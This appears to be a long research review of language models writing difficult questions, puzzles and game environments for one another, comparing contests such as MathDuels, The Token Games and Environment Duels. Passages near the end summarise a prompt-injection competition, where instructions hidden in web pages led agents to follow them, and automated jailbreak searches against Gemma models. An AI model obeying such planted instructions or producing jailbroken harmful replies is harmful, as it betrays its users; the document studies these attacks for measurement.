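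A puzzle can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with how well its author solves puzzles. GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with six lines of code that effectively required finding a divisor of a huge number. The intended divisor was the 39-digit prime 2^127 − 1. Multiplying large numbers is much easier than factoring the product, so an author can build such a puzzle without being able to solve it from scratch.

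### The same model with less effort

Models differ in size, training data and much else, so a correlation across them can't isolate what makes a model good at writing questions. Comparing one model at two levels of reasoning effort removes most of those differences. The two contests allow six such comparisons.

| Model | Solving, higher effort | Solving, low effort | Writing, higher effort | Writing, low effort |
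|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (*MathDuels* rating) | 2214 | 1797 | 1624 | 1208 |
| GPT-5.4 (*MathDuels* rating) | 2268 | 1958 | 1473 | 1315 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (*MathDuels* rating) | 1922 | 1568 | 1218 | 1091 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (*MathDuels* rating) | 1944 | 1264 | 1401 | 1226 |
| GPT-5.5 (puzzles solved; rounds won as author) | 97.6% | 89.3% | 38.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (puzzles solved; rounds won as author) | 92.0% | 85.5% | 16.9% | 12.3% |

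Solving and writing skill both fell in all six pairs. This is better evidence that the two are linked than either correlation, because each model is compared with itself. The two skills didn't always fall by the same amount. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 420 points on each scale, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 680 points as a solver and only 175 as an author.

At low effort, GPT-5.5 lost most of its wins as an author because it often failed to solve its own puzzles. Its sample solution failed in 66.4 percent of rounds, up from 9.7 percent. Its valid puzzles also became easier, but this change was smaller, with opponents failing 28.3 percent of them, down from 42.3 percent. The low setting cut GPT-5.5's output over the tournament to about an eighth, from 10.8 million tokens to 1.4 million. Claude Opus 4.7, which lost much less, still wrote about 40 percent as much as before.

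Effort may also explain a strange result from the first version of the tournament. GPT-5.2, run at its default medium effort, failed to solve 88 of the 90 puzzles it wrote and didn't win a single round as author. In *MathDuels*, at high effort, the same model ranked third as both author and solver. The contests differ in other ways, so effort may not be the full explanation, but the difference is in the same direction as the results in the table.

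Writing more tokens doesn't make a weak model a good author. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 17.4 million tokens over the tournament, well above GPT-5.5's total, but won only 13 of its 714 rounds as author. Although it rarely failed on its own puzzles, they were too easy, and opponents solved 98 percent of the valid ones.

### Harder puzzles as a duel goes on

In *The Token Games*, an author model can also improve by learning how its earlier puzzles fared. Opponents failed 16.5 percent of the valid puzzles in the first round and 25 percent by the sixth, after which the rate moved between about 22 and 26 percent without a clear trend. The authors also wrote more ambitious puzzles, and they lost more rounds to their own faulty solutions, from 22.5 percent in the first round to about 28 percent in the last. Overall, they still did better, winning 12.7 percent of first rounds and 19 percent of last ones.

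These figures might also reflect distraction, since by the last round a solver has to read the record of 13 earlier rounds. Henniger and Poesia tested for this by giving the puzzles from the first version of the tournament to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini without the record. The later puzzles were still harder. GPT-5.2's success rate fell by about 2.5 percentage points with each successive round of puzzles, and GPT-5 mini's fell by about 1.1.

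*MathDuels*, by contrast, has models make their draft problems harder without telling them whether any solver could answer the previous draft. The contest may therefore understate how hard their problems could become.

### The exceptions change with the contest

Seven models took part in both contests, although their versions and effort settings may not match exactly. Where a model had two *MathDuels* entries, the table shows the high-effort one.

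| Model | *MathDuels*: solver rating | *MathDuels*: author rating | *The Token Games*: puzzles solved | *The Token Games*: rounds won as author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 98.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 85.7% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1950 | 1020 | 79.8% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1944 | 1401 | 72.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1932 | 1254 | 88.5% | 13.3% |
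| GPT-5.4 mini | 1922 | 1218 | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1826 | 1072 | 71.9% | 6.9% |

Among these seven, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the two best authors in both contests, and DeepSeek V3.2 is near the bottom in both. The exceptions in one contest are mostly not exceptions in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 won almost twice as many rounds with its Python puzzles. Grok 4.20, the worst author in *MathDuels*, is in the middle of this group in *The Token Games*, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

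The rules explain some of this. In the puzzle contest, an author who gives a wrong answer key loses the whole round. In *MathDuels*, the verifier can replace the key with a correct answer and keep the problem, and the author loses only some of the credit. The puzzle contest's stricter rule hurts Gemini 3 Flash, whose sample solutions failed in 51.8 percent of its rounds. Its valid puzzles were about as hard as GPT-5.4 mini's.

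Which model is the best author therefore depends on what it is asked to write. The finding that Grok 4.20 writes easy questions applies to one kind of mathematics problem produced by one set of prompts. The general rule that better solvers write harder questions also has limits. In *Environment Duels* (2026), where models build task environments for one another instead of writing questions, smaller models, rather than the strongest solvers, built the hardest environments.

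### Writing to a chosen difficulty

In both contests, an author does well by writing the hardest valid question it can. *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) set a narrower task, to write a mathematics question that exactly one of two given models would answer correctly. Impossible and trivial questions both fail this test.

The author first sends four trial questions to both models and receives a short summary of each reply, then writes its final question. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that question three times to supply the reference answer, and Pratt and colleagues discard the question if the three answers disagree. They used 20 models as solvers, from small open ones with 1.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini Flash models. Each author wrote ten final questions for each of the 190 possible pairs.

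| Author | Final questions that exactly one model solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

The more capable author models mostly did better, and the weaker ones mainly failed by writing questions that both models could solve. Surprisingly, a model with 4 billion parameters did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Five authors are too few for a meaningful correlation.

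A model that always wrote questions of the same middling difficulty would still hit some of these targets by chance. To check for this, Pratt and colleagues had each author model write questions for one pair of weak models and one pair of strong ones, then gave both sets to a separate small model. When the author was strong, the small model failed far more of the questions written for the strong pair than of those written for the weak pair. When the author was weaker, there was little or no difference between the two sets, even though the author had seen four rounds of evidence of how strong its opponents were.

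Gemini 3.1 Pro also had trouble separating two strong models, and tended to write questions that both could solve. It did best when one model in the pair was small and the other large, because many different questions can separate such a pair. A test for frontier models has to separate strong models, which requires very hard questions that target a weakness only one of them has.

Pratt and colleagues also tested whether learning to write questions makes a model better at solving them. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to write well-aimed questions, without ever rewarding it for correct answers. Its average score on 400 olympiad-style problems rose from 43.9 to 44.9 percent, but its score on one of three smaller tests fell slightly. The one-point gain is weak evidence that practice at writing questions improves solving.

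### Newer models as authors

If better solvers write harder questions, the newest models should write problems that earlier models get wrong more often. *MathDuels* found this for its two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues counted the problems that at least one of the three most accurate other solvers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5) got wrong. These made up 27.6 percent of the problems by the two newest models and 8.0 percent of those by the other 17 entrants.

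The size of the newcomers' sample is unclear. Xu and colleagues put it at 275 problems, but two authors with 30 problems each would have written 60. They don't explain the difference, which could reflect a larger run or a mistake. The percentages would fit the main run if the verifier had rejected two of the newcomers' 60 problems, because 16 of 58 is 27.6 percent and 40 of the remaining 501 is 8.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for the newcomers is 18 to 40 percent with 58 problems and 23 to 33 percent with 275. Both ranges lie above the interval for the others, which is about 6 to 11 percent.

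The comparison slightly favors the newcomers, because the three older solvers wrote some of the other 501 problems themselves, and each of those problems had only two chances to defeat one of the three. This effect is far too small to explain a threefold gap. A bigger caution is that the other 17 entrants include low-effort runs of the same two new models, so a recent release date was not enough to put an entrant in the successful group.

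In *The Token Games*, GPT-5.5 won 38.2 percent of its rounds as author, compared with 60.4 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, although the two were nearly equal as solvers. GPT-5.5 also wrote less than half as many tokens, which may partly explain the difference. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won 28.7 percent of its rounds as author, up from 16.9 percent for Opus 4.7, while solving slightly fewer of its opponents' puzzles.

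Newer models have since overtaken all of these. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's is Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has moved on to Gemini 4. All three companies' new models are ranked in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of legal work, where GPT-6.2 Astra is first at 41.4 percent. None of them took part in the published rounds of *MathDuels* or *The Token Games*. Because they are strong solvers, they would probably write harder questions than most of the models tested, but the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is a reason to measure that for each new model.

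## Why skill at writing questions can differ from skill at solving them

It seems natural that the best solver should also be the best author. The argument for this is short:

1. An author has to know the right answer to its question, or nobody can mark the replies.
2. A model knows only the answers it can find.
3. So no model can write a valid question harder than those it can solve, and the best solver can write the hardest ones.

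Both premises have exceptions. Even if they were always true, the conclusion would only set an upper limit on how well a model can write questions, and a strong solver can fall far below that limit, as Grok 4.20 did in *MathDuels*.

### Authors that got their own answers wrong

In *MathDuels*, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem about counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its own answer was 199, but the correct answer is 98, which 16 of 19 models gave. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a sound problem about an operator on a space of functions and also got its own problem wrong. Xu and colleagues report that 15 of 17 other models correctly answered 1/π.

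Both models wrote valid questions that they couldn't answer, so a question writer doesn't need to know the right answer if someone else can supply it. Pratt and colleagues rely on this in *Ask-E*, where another model supplies the reference answer. The questions are still limited to those the strongest solver can answer, because some model has to find the answer.

### Choosing the answer first

An author can stump even the strongest solver by choosing the answer first and building the question around it. For example, given the numbers 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13, the author could add 8 and 13 and ask which of the five numbers sum to 21. Because 3, 8 and 10 also sum to 21, a checker has to accept any correct selection. Five numbers have only 32 possible selections and forty have about a trillion, but the author has to do only a few more additions.

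Hash puzzles show a wider gap between writing and solving. A hash function scrambles any text into a string of fixed length, and is designed to be easy to compute but as hard as possible to reverse. To write a puzzle, a model picks a phrase, publishes its hash and sets the phrase as the answer. Without its notes, the model would find the puzzle as hard as any other solver would.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, based a training method on this gap between writing problems and solving them. A model writes short Python programs that generate new problems and check the answers, then learns by solving those problems. Some programs choose an answer first and build the problem around it, as in a hash puzzle. Others compute the answer with an algorithm that the model can write but can't reliably carry out without running code, such as sorting a long list.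 A solver that could run code would find the sorting problems easy, but not a well-made hash puzzle. Before accepting a program, Shi and colleagues have the model that wrote it try eight of its problems, and they keep the program only if the model solves at least one and fails at least one.

Training on the problems also raised the average benchmark score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 72.4 to 74.8, while training on a fixed public dataset or on handmade programs lowered it.

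*The Token Games* shows how often models write puzzles beyond their own ability without being told to. After the tournament, Henniger and Poesia had each model solve its own valid puzzles again without its notes. The models solved 90 percent overall, but GPT-5.4, the strongest author, solved only 83 percent of its own. Opponents had failed 431 of GPT-5.4's puzzles. It solved 332 of these itself and failed the other 99, just under a quarter. Each model had only one attempt, so some of the 99 failures may be slips, but the inference from skill at solving to skill at writing seems to hold for most of GPT-5.4's hard puzzles and fail for a sizable minority.

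Planted answers probably explain much of that minority, although Henniger and Poesia don't give a breakdown. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, and about half of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography. In a test outside the duels, three models solved 45 percent of the cryptography puzzles, compared with 93 percent of those about perfect squares.

Writing a question around a chosen answer still takes skill, because the author has to calculate the question correctly from the answer. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a small encryption puzzle with the solution 123456 and lost the round because it got the arithmetic wrong. GPT-5.5 lost a round because it recalled one digit of a 64-digit constant incorrectly. Strong solvers tend to make fewer such mistakes, which may be one reason they still led that contest.

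A planted answer can also make a question useless, as when a hash puzzle defeats every model and so reveals nothing about any of them. Pratt and colleagues give the example of guessing a number between one and a million, which is too hard for every solver and takes no skill to set. They argue that writing a question one model can solve and another can't takes real skill, because the author must understand the path to the solution. That seems too strong, since an author of number-selection puzzles could add numbers until the weaker model failed, much as Shi and colleagues measure difficulty by having a model try the problems. But understanding the solution reduces the number of trials needed, which matters in *Ask-E*, where authors get only four.

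### Nine models build games for one another

The best solvers in *Environment Duels*, a study that involved three of the four *MathDuels* researchers, did not write the hardest tasks. Nine models each wrote ten environments, which are small text games that run as Python programs. The player has at most 24 actions, sees only what the program prints, and either wins or loses. In one game by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the player has to repair a damaged cooling system before the coolant runs out. Two of the possible faults give nearly identical readings, and the temperature probe may also be wrong. The player has to check the probe and then find a test that tells the two faults apart.

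The author also writes a hint, which should explain the key insight without giving away the solution. The author is instructed to build a game that capable players lose without the hint and win with it. It plans the game and hint, writes the code in a separate session, and reviews the result in a fresh one.

All nine models, including the author, then play the game from four starting positions, with and without the hint. The author receives summary statistics and three pairs of complete attempts by other models. It may then revise the game, the hint or both once, and all nine models play again. With 90 games, nine players, four positions, two hint conditions and two versions, there are 12,960 plays in total.

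The scores come from the revised games. A game's difficulty is the share of plays without the hint that the nine models lost.

| Model | Rank as solver | Rank for difficulty as author | Tokens used on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Top two | Fourth or lower | 222 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Top two | Fourth or lower | 45 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Third | First | 457 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Fourth | Top three | 132 million |
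| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Seventh | Top three | 505 million |

The three models that wrote the hardest games are all compact. Their games were difficult for strong players too. Claude Opus 5 failed at least once on ten of the 90 games, and these three models wrote nine of those ten. GPT-5.6 Sol won 75 percent of its plays on DeepSeek's games, while DeepSeek won 92 percent of its plays on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

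Revision made the games harder for players without the hint, whose pass rate fell from 84.9 to 78.5 percent. With the hint, the pass rate stayed at about 91 or 92 percent, so the hint's benefit roughly doubled, from 6.3 to 13.4 percentage points. Most of the added difficulty was the kind the instructions asked for, which a player could overcome with the right insight.

Hints from the strongest solvers turned 17.7 percent of the weakest players' wins into losses, compared with at most 7.7 percent for other models' hints. Strong solvers tended to describe the mechanism and leave the player to work out the strategy, while weaker solvers named the trap and the right move. Weak players given a strong solver's hint often committed to a plan too early in games they had won without it by exploring slowly.

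The hardest games were also not the best training material. The researchers trained four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, each on 200 games written by a different model. GPT-5.6 Sol's games raised the average score on five benchmarks by 2.0 points, Qwen's own by 1.3, Inkling-Small's by 1.1 and DeepSeek's by only 0.1. The comparison covers only four game-writing models, with one training run for each, but it suggests that a model that is good at writing hard tests can still produce poor training material.

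### Faulty games among the hard ones

Some of the difficulty may come from unfair games. The researchers audited the three starting positions, out of 360, from which all nine models lost, either with the hint or without it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found a winning sequence of moves for each position, but both models and a manual review judged all three invalid. One position came from a game by Qwen3.8-27B that revealed the delivery deadlines only after players had made the delivery. The other two came from a game by Gemini 3.8 Flash in which the stated temperature rule didn't match the code.

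Both faulty games came from the three authors with the hardest sets, and the fault in one of them could pass for good design. From the bad position in Qwen's game, no model won without the hint and eight of nine won with it, which is nearly perfect by the contest's standard. An author can produce this pattern by leaving a necessary rule out of the game and putting it in the hint. The instructions forbid that, and authors check for it when they review their games. But the audit skipped every position from which at least one model won with the hint and at least one won without it, and it left the other starting positions of the two faulty games in the scores. Nobody knows how much of the three authors' lead would remain after a full audit.

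### Why the strongest solvers didn't lead

Luck is the easiest explanation to check. Each author wrote only ten games, compared with 30 problems in *MathDuels* and 714 puzzles in *The Token Games*. Claude failed ten games. If authorship made no difference, the chance that three authors chosen in advance wrote at least nine of them would be about 1 in 6,400. But the researchers chose these three out of 84 possible trios because their games were hard, which raises the chance to at most about 1 in 77. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it could easily have changed the authors' exact ranking.

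The models in *Environment Duels* also covered a narrow range of ability, with none as weak as GPT-4o. In *The Token Games*, solving and writing were only loosely related among the best solvers, so one would expect a loose relationship in *Environment Duels* too. The narrow range can explain why the best solvers didn't clearly lead at writing, but not why Gemini 3.8 Flash, seventh of nine as a solver, wrote some of the hardest games.

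The goals also differed. *The Token Games* told authors to make puzzles as hard as possible, and *MathDuels* also asked for difficult problems. In *Environment Duels*, a game failed its purpose if players lost even with the hint. A strong author could have made its games easier for that reason, but this is conjecture, because nobody reran the contest with instructions to maximize difficulty.

*Environment Duels* also requires authors only to argue in writing that a winning strategy exists, not to show that they can win, whereas *The Token Games* penalizes authors whose sample solutions fail. This rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because solving and writing skill remain strongly correlated in *The Token Games* even without the rounds lost to failed sample solutions.

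*Environment Duels* favors training as the explanation for this difference. DeepSeek reports that it trained V4.1-Flash with automated pipelines in which agents invent tasks, build environments and adjust their difficulty, which is close to what the contest measures. A model could also plausibly learn to write attacks without becoming a better solver, since Perez and colleagues greatly increased the rate of offensive replies by rewarding the question-writing model for eliciting them. But the evidence that training explains the difference here is one company's description of one model. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, with and without this training.

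The effect of feedback is harder to judge. Each authoring model saw only other models' attempts, so Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol learned mostly from weaker players, whose attempts may have exposed fewer of the shortcuts worth closing. GPT-5.6 Sol left its games essentially unchanged, and Claude changed its games less than the average model did. The researchers suggest that strong models may also be overconfident in their first designs. They didn't test either idea, and their figures don't show that better solvers generally adapt less. Across all nine authoring models, the correlation between solving skill and the change in difficulty was 0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

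Gemini 3.8 Flash mainly rewrote its hints in response to feedback, so most of the difficulty of its games must have been there from the start. The overall drop in the pass rate isn't clearly due to feedback either, because there was no comparison with authors that revised their games without seeing any attempts. In *MathDuels*, a rewriting step with no feedback made problems much harder.

Effort may be the most underrated explanation. Every model ran at its highest reasoning setting, but DeepSeek and Gemini each used more than ten times as many design tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and more than twice as many as Claude. In both earlier contests, higher reasoning effort was associated with harder questions. Qwen3.8-27B fits this pattern less well because it wrote harder games than Claude with fewer design tokens. The token counts also include repairs, so a high total may partly reflect trouble with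 the code. Giving every model the same budget would help show how much effort matters, but nobody has done this yet.

### Models are poor judges of what they will get wrong

To write a question that exposes a weakness, a model has to predict what the solver will get wrong. Models do this badly even when they are the solver. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably fail, give the correct answer, and explain why they would miss it. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they could answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and said it might pick Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which of several fruits isn't botanically a berry. Both answered their own questions correctly.

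A model can write a question that it couldn't answer later by planting the answer, even though the argument from solving to writing suggests that a model able to supply the answer while writing should also be able to answer later. Ezra and colleagues point out that a model could have chosen a four-word phrase and asked for its second word, given only the phrase's hash. No model in their experiment did this, and none objected that the task was impossible. The experiment was a small addition to a larger study, reported no failure rates, and used models that are now old. GPT-5.4's many hash puzzles show that a later model does use such tricks, at least when the goal is to beat another model.

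The main study tested something closer to a question writer's everyday judgment by giving models four questions with their answers and asking them to rank the questions by how hard they would find them. The researchers then compared each ranking with the model's actual results, counting questions it got wrong as harder than those it got right and, among questions with the same result, those with longer replies as harder. The larger models put about 70 percent of the pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Four reasoning models answered more questions correctly than four models without reasoning (88.2 versus 80.1 percent) but were no better at ranking difficulty (68.3 versus 68.7 percent).

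*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found similar gaps in newer models. In one example, inserting a short misleading statement into a grade-school arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When separately shown both versions, each model said the change would not affect its answer. Across the benchmark, models predicted their own behavior somewhat better than a simple rule based on averages, but were far from reliable.

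If models had private knowledge of their own weak spots, each should predict its own behavior better than another model can. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained small open models to predict how often an edit would change a model's answer, then had them make predictions about one another. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behavior better than Llama did, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage in predicting themselves. There is therefore no consistent evidence that a model predicts its own failures best, though larger models may differ.

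Models often mispredict how other models will answer, too. To create their training data, Zeng and colleagues had a separate model propose edits meant to change a target model's answer. It misjudged the target often enough that they tested every edit on the target and sent the failed ones back for revision.

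## Questions aimed at one model and tried on others

Models are poor at predicting which questions a solver will get wrong, so researchers often start from observed failures. They find out where one target model fails, have a model write similar questions, and give those questions unchanged to other models. How well the questions work on the other models depends largely on how strong those models are compared with the target.

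### How task elicitation works

Brown and colleagues call their version of this method task elicitation. It begins with a seed benchmark, an existing test with known answers. The researchers run the target model on this test and save its answers and written reasoning. They then give some of the correct and incorrect answers to an author model, often GPT-4o, which generates a hypothesis about what the target gets wrong and a new question to test that hypothesis.

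Some of the legal reasoning seed questions are about how accurate a company's statements must be before a merger can go ahead. In one case, the author model noted that the target had confused different standards of accuracy, then invented a contract clause with several layers of conditions and wrote a question about which standard applied.

The researchers keep only the questions that the target gets wrong, have a judge model check them for errors, and measure their similarity to make sure they vary. The author model can use these results to write more questions. Finally, a program clusters the hypotheses and questions and describes each cluster in a sentence. For example, the researchers found that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, tends to accept false claims that the prompt repeats.

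The author model wrote harder legal questions when it could read the target model's reasoning, but not harder questions about politeness or common misconceptions. This is probably because a legal answer depends on several steps, and the reasoning shows which step went wrong.

Forecasting needs a different kind of scoring, since nobody can yet check a prediction about 2030. Brown and colleagues test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. The model gives the probability *a* of one event, the probability *b* of a second event if the first happens, and the probability *c* that both happen. Consistent forecasts satisfy c = ab, and the score measures how far the model is from that:

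inconsistency = |ab − c| / √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + β)

Here β is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that Facebook will introduce fact-checking, a 50 percent chance that misinformation will then fall by more than 15 percent, and a 50 percent chance that both will happen. The last figure should be 30 percent. Ignoring β, the inconsistency is 0.2 / √0.40, or about 0.32, just above the 0.30 threshold for a difficult question. This kind of test has no answer key, so a model can't fail because the key is wrong.

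In these forecasting runs, inconsistency depended more on which model wrote the questions than on which model answered them. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions instead of Llama 3.1 70B, the average inconsistency rose from 0.33 to 0.62 for GPT-4o and from 0.37 to 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B. When the same model wrote the questions, the averages for the two answering models differed by less than 0.1.

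### Weaker models

Brown and colleagues tested whether questions aimed at a stronger model also worked on a weaker one, for instance whether questions aimed at Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on Llama 3.1 70B. They generally did in tests of politeness judgments in four languages, common misconceptions, legal reasoning and forecasting. The researchers found similar evidence for cyberbullying and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). Legal questions typically worked on several models.

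Filtering by each target's failures would by itself produce much of this pattern, because it brings back the asymmetry built into a shared pool. The filter removes the easy candidates when the target is strong enough to answer them correctly, but keeps many of them when the target is weak.

The filter would also explain the o1-mini exception. A poor forecaster gives inconsistent forecasts even on easy questions, so easy questions pass the filter too. Someone choosing a target model for a forecasting test should therefore compare how well the candidates forecast rather than their overall rank.

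Part of the transfer in legal reasoning may come from faulty questions. One sample question quotes a clause that requires a company's statements to be true, except for failures too small to cause a "Material Adverse Effect". The reference answer says the statements must be accurate in all respects, "without regard to any exceptions", which appears to be wrong because the clause contains an exception. If the judge model misses this error, it will mark any model that reads the clause carefully as wrong, and the question will transfer very well.

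The question sets are also small. Brown and colleagues say a typical run produces 40 questions. If a second model failed 30 of them, the transfer rate would be 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 86 percent. Modest differences between domains or pairs of models could easily be due to chance.

The clusters show a model's specific weaknesses better than overall rates do. Brown and colleagues rank the clusters by how poorly results on each one match the models' order on the seed benchmark. Questions that require close attention to detail rank low because, as expected, only the weaker models fail them. Questions about repeated falsehoods rank high because o3-mini fails them while some weaker models get them right, a reversal that neither the arithmetic nor general difficulty explains.

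*MathAttack* (2023) found the same downward pattern in older models. It altered math word problems until a model failed them, then tried them on other models. Problems that defeated larger models also defeated smaller ones, more often when the gap in ability was wider, but problems that defeated smaller models didn't defeat larger ones. The same asymmetry appeared between models with worked examples in their prompts and models without them. Weaker models' higher failure rates predict the direction of all these differences. But for almost no problems to transfer upward, the larger models must rarely fail such problems, or the alterations must exploit something peculiar to the smaller ones.

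*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people, not models, wrote prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. Forty-four attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the comparison, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten the most vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable ones.

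The direction of this result again follows from the arithmetic. But the researchers also tried attacks from different sources on the same model, which holds that model's weakness constant. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10 percent of the time on every other model except Opus, while attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded at least 44 percent of the time. The set that beat Opus therefore contained more powerful attacks. That may be because people tried harder against a tough target, or because only the best of many ordinary attempts succeeded. With only 44 attacks, each rate is uncertain by about 10 to 15 percentage points either way.

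### GPT-4's questions for itself

GPT-4 revised a set of question patterns over two rounds before using them to write the 1,835 questions in the test by Chen and colleagues. For each pattern, it wrote 40 trial questions, people commented on whether each one had fooled GPT-4, and GPT-4 rewrote the pattern based on the comments.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "False premise" questions presuppose something that doesn't exist. "Odd patterns" are unusual operations, such as ordering words by where their vowels come in the alphabet. "Text editing" means replacing letters or sorting words by several rules at once.

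| Model | All | False premise | Obscure facts | Counting | Logic | Syntax | Odd patterns | Dates | Text editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, graded by people | 45.0 | 68 | 66 | 22 | 68 | 57 | 42 | 38 | 9 |
| GPT-4, graded by GPT-4 | 47.6 | 66 | 70 | 23 | 71 | 60 | 47 | 43 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 31 | 42 | 31 | 45 | 43 | 35 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9 | 50 | 43 | 14 | 40 | 44 | 24 | 23 | 3 |
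| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24.5 | 41 | 34 | 21 | 35 | 30 | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.3 | 44 | 31 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Phi-3 7B | 17.3 | 12 | 22 | 15 | 38 | 20 | 21 | 9 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.9 | 25 | 24 | 8 | 18 | 27 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 12.6 | 18 | 18 | 8 | 17 | 26 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.3 | 0 | 24 | 7 | 14 | 27 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 11.2 | 18 | 19 | 5 | 14 | 22 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
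| Gemma 7B | 9.7 | 26 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 1 | 19 | 5 | 14 | 23 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 7.7 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

GPT-4 did better than every other model on questions aimed at GPT-4. Selecting questions that a model fails usually lowers that model's score relative to others, but this effect was weak here because Chen and colleagues chose whole question patterns based on GPT-4's failures, then kept the final questions whether or not GPT-4 answered them correctly.

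GPT-4 may also have had an unfair advantage, because people wrote the reference answers by checking and correcting its replies, and any error they missed counted in its favor. That could help explain why GPT-4o scored 16 points below GPT-4, and why GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model, beat Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4's lead over GPT-4o is largest on false premises, followed by obscure facts and logic. GPT-4o did better on counting, where anyone can check the answer against the sentence. Bias in grading is a smaller problem, because GPT-4 scored only 2.7 points higher when it graded itself than when people graded it.

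The questions carry over to weaker models. Llama 2 7B Chat failed 98.2 percent of the 1,010 questions that GPT-4 failed, which is the transfer rate. But it also failed 92.3 percent of the whole set, so the lift (the ratio of those two rates) is only 1.06, close to the maximum of 1.08 for a model that fails so often. The transfer rate from Llama to GPT-4 works out to about 59 percent, and it is lower only because GPT-4 fails less often overall.

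Llama's two scores imply that it solved about 15 percent of the 825 questions GPT-4 got right, which makes it about eight times as likely to solve these as the ones GPT-4 failed. The two models clearly found many of the same questions hard. The figures don't show whether they share a particular weakness, since ordinary differences in difficulty would have the same effect. Trained annotators got about 92 percent right on a sample of 100, so most of the questions were manageable for people.

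Chen and colleagues then tried to fix the weaknesses by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 of the questions. Its score on 1,000 others rose from 7.4 to 10.4 percent. Most of the gain came from questions with false premises, where its score rose from 8 to 31 percent. Before fine-tuning, it had answered a question about a Scottish railway's solar-powered train of 1858 by estimating the train's efficiency at around 15 percent. Afterwards, it replied that there was no record of such a train.

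The model may have learned to deny that things exist more than it learned to recognize false premises. After training, it answered more than half of the false-premise questions by denying that something existed, while its score on obscure but real facts fell from 15 to 10 percent. Results were similar when the training and test questions covered different subjects, so the model hadn't merely memorized which trains and tournaments were fictional. Training didn't help at all on text editing. That would fit the suspicion that tokenization causes the errors, though 500 examples and one small model are too few to establish it.

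When Llama 3 70B tried to describe its own failures, it did much worse than GPT-4 had. It proposed 19 patterns, many of them vague, such as "Lack of Context" and "Misunderstanding of Instructions", and it missed counting, logic and text editing. It identified false premises as a problem but couldn't write false-premise questions that fooled it, even though it got 56 percent of GPT-4's false-premise questions wrong.

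These scores are all for models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether current models would still fail the questions. The counting and editing tasks are easy for any model that can run code.

### Models of similar strength

When two models fail equally often, the built-in asymmetry disappears, and general ability can't explain why some questions carry over better than others. Attacks on safety training often carry over poorly, even between closely related models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran a separate automated search for attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then tried each set of attacks on the other three. The attacks drew harmful replies 12.3 to 33.7 percent of the time from the generation they were built against, but only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time from the others.

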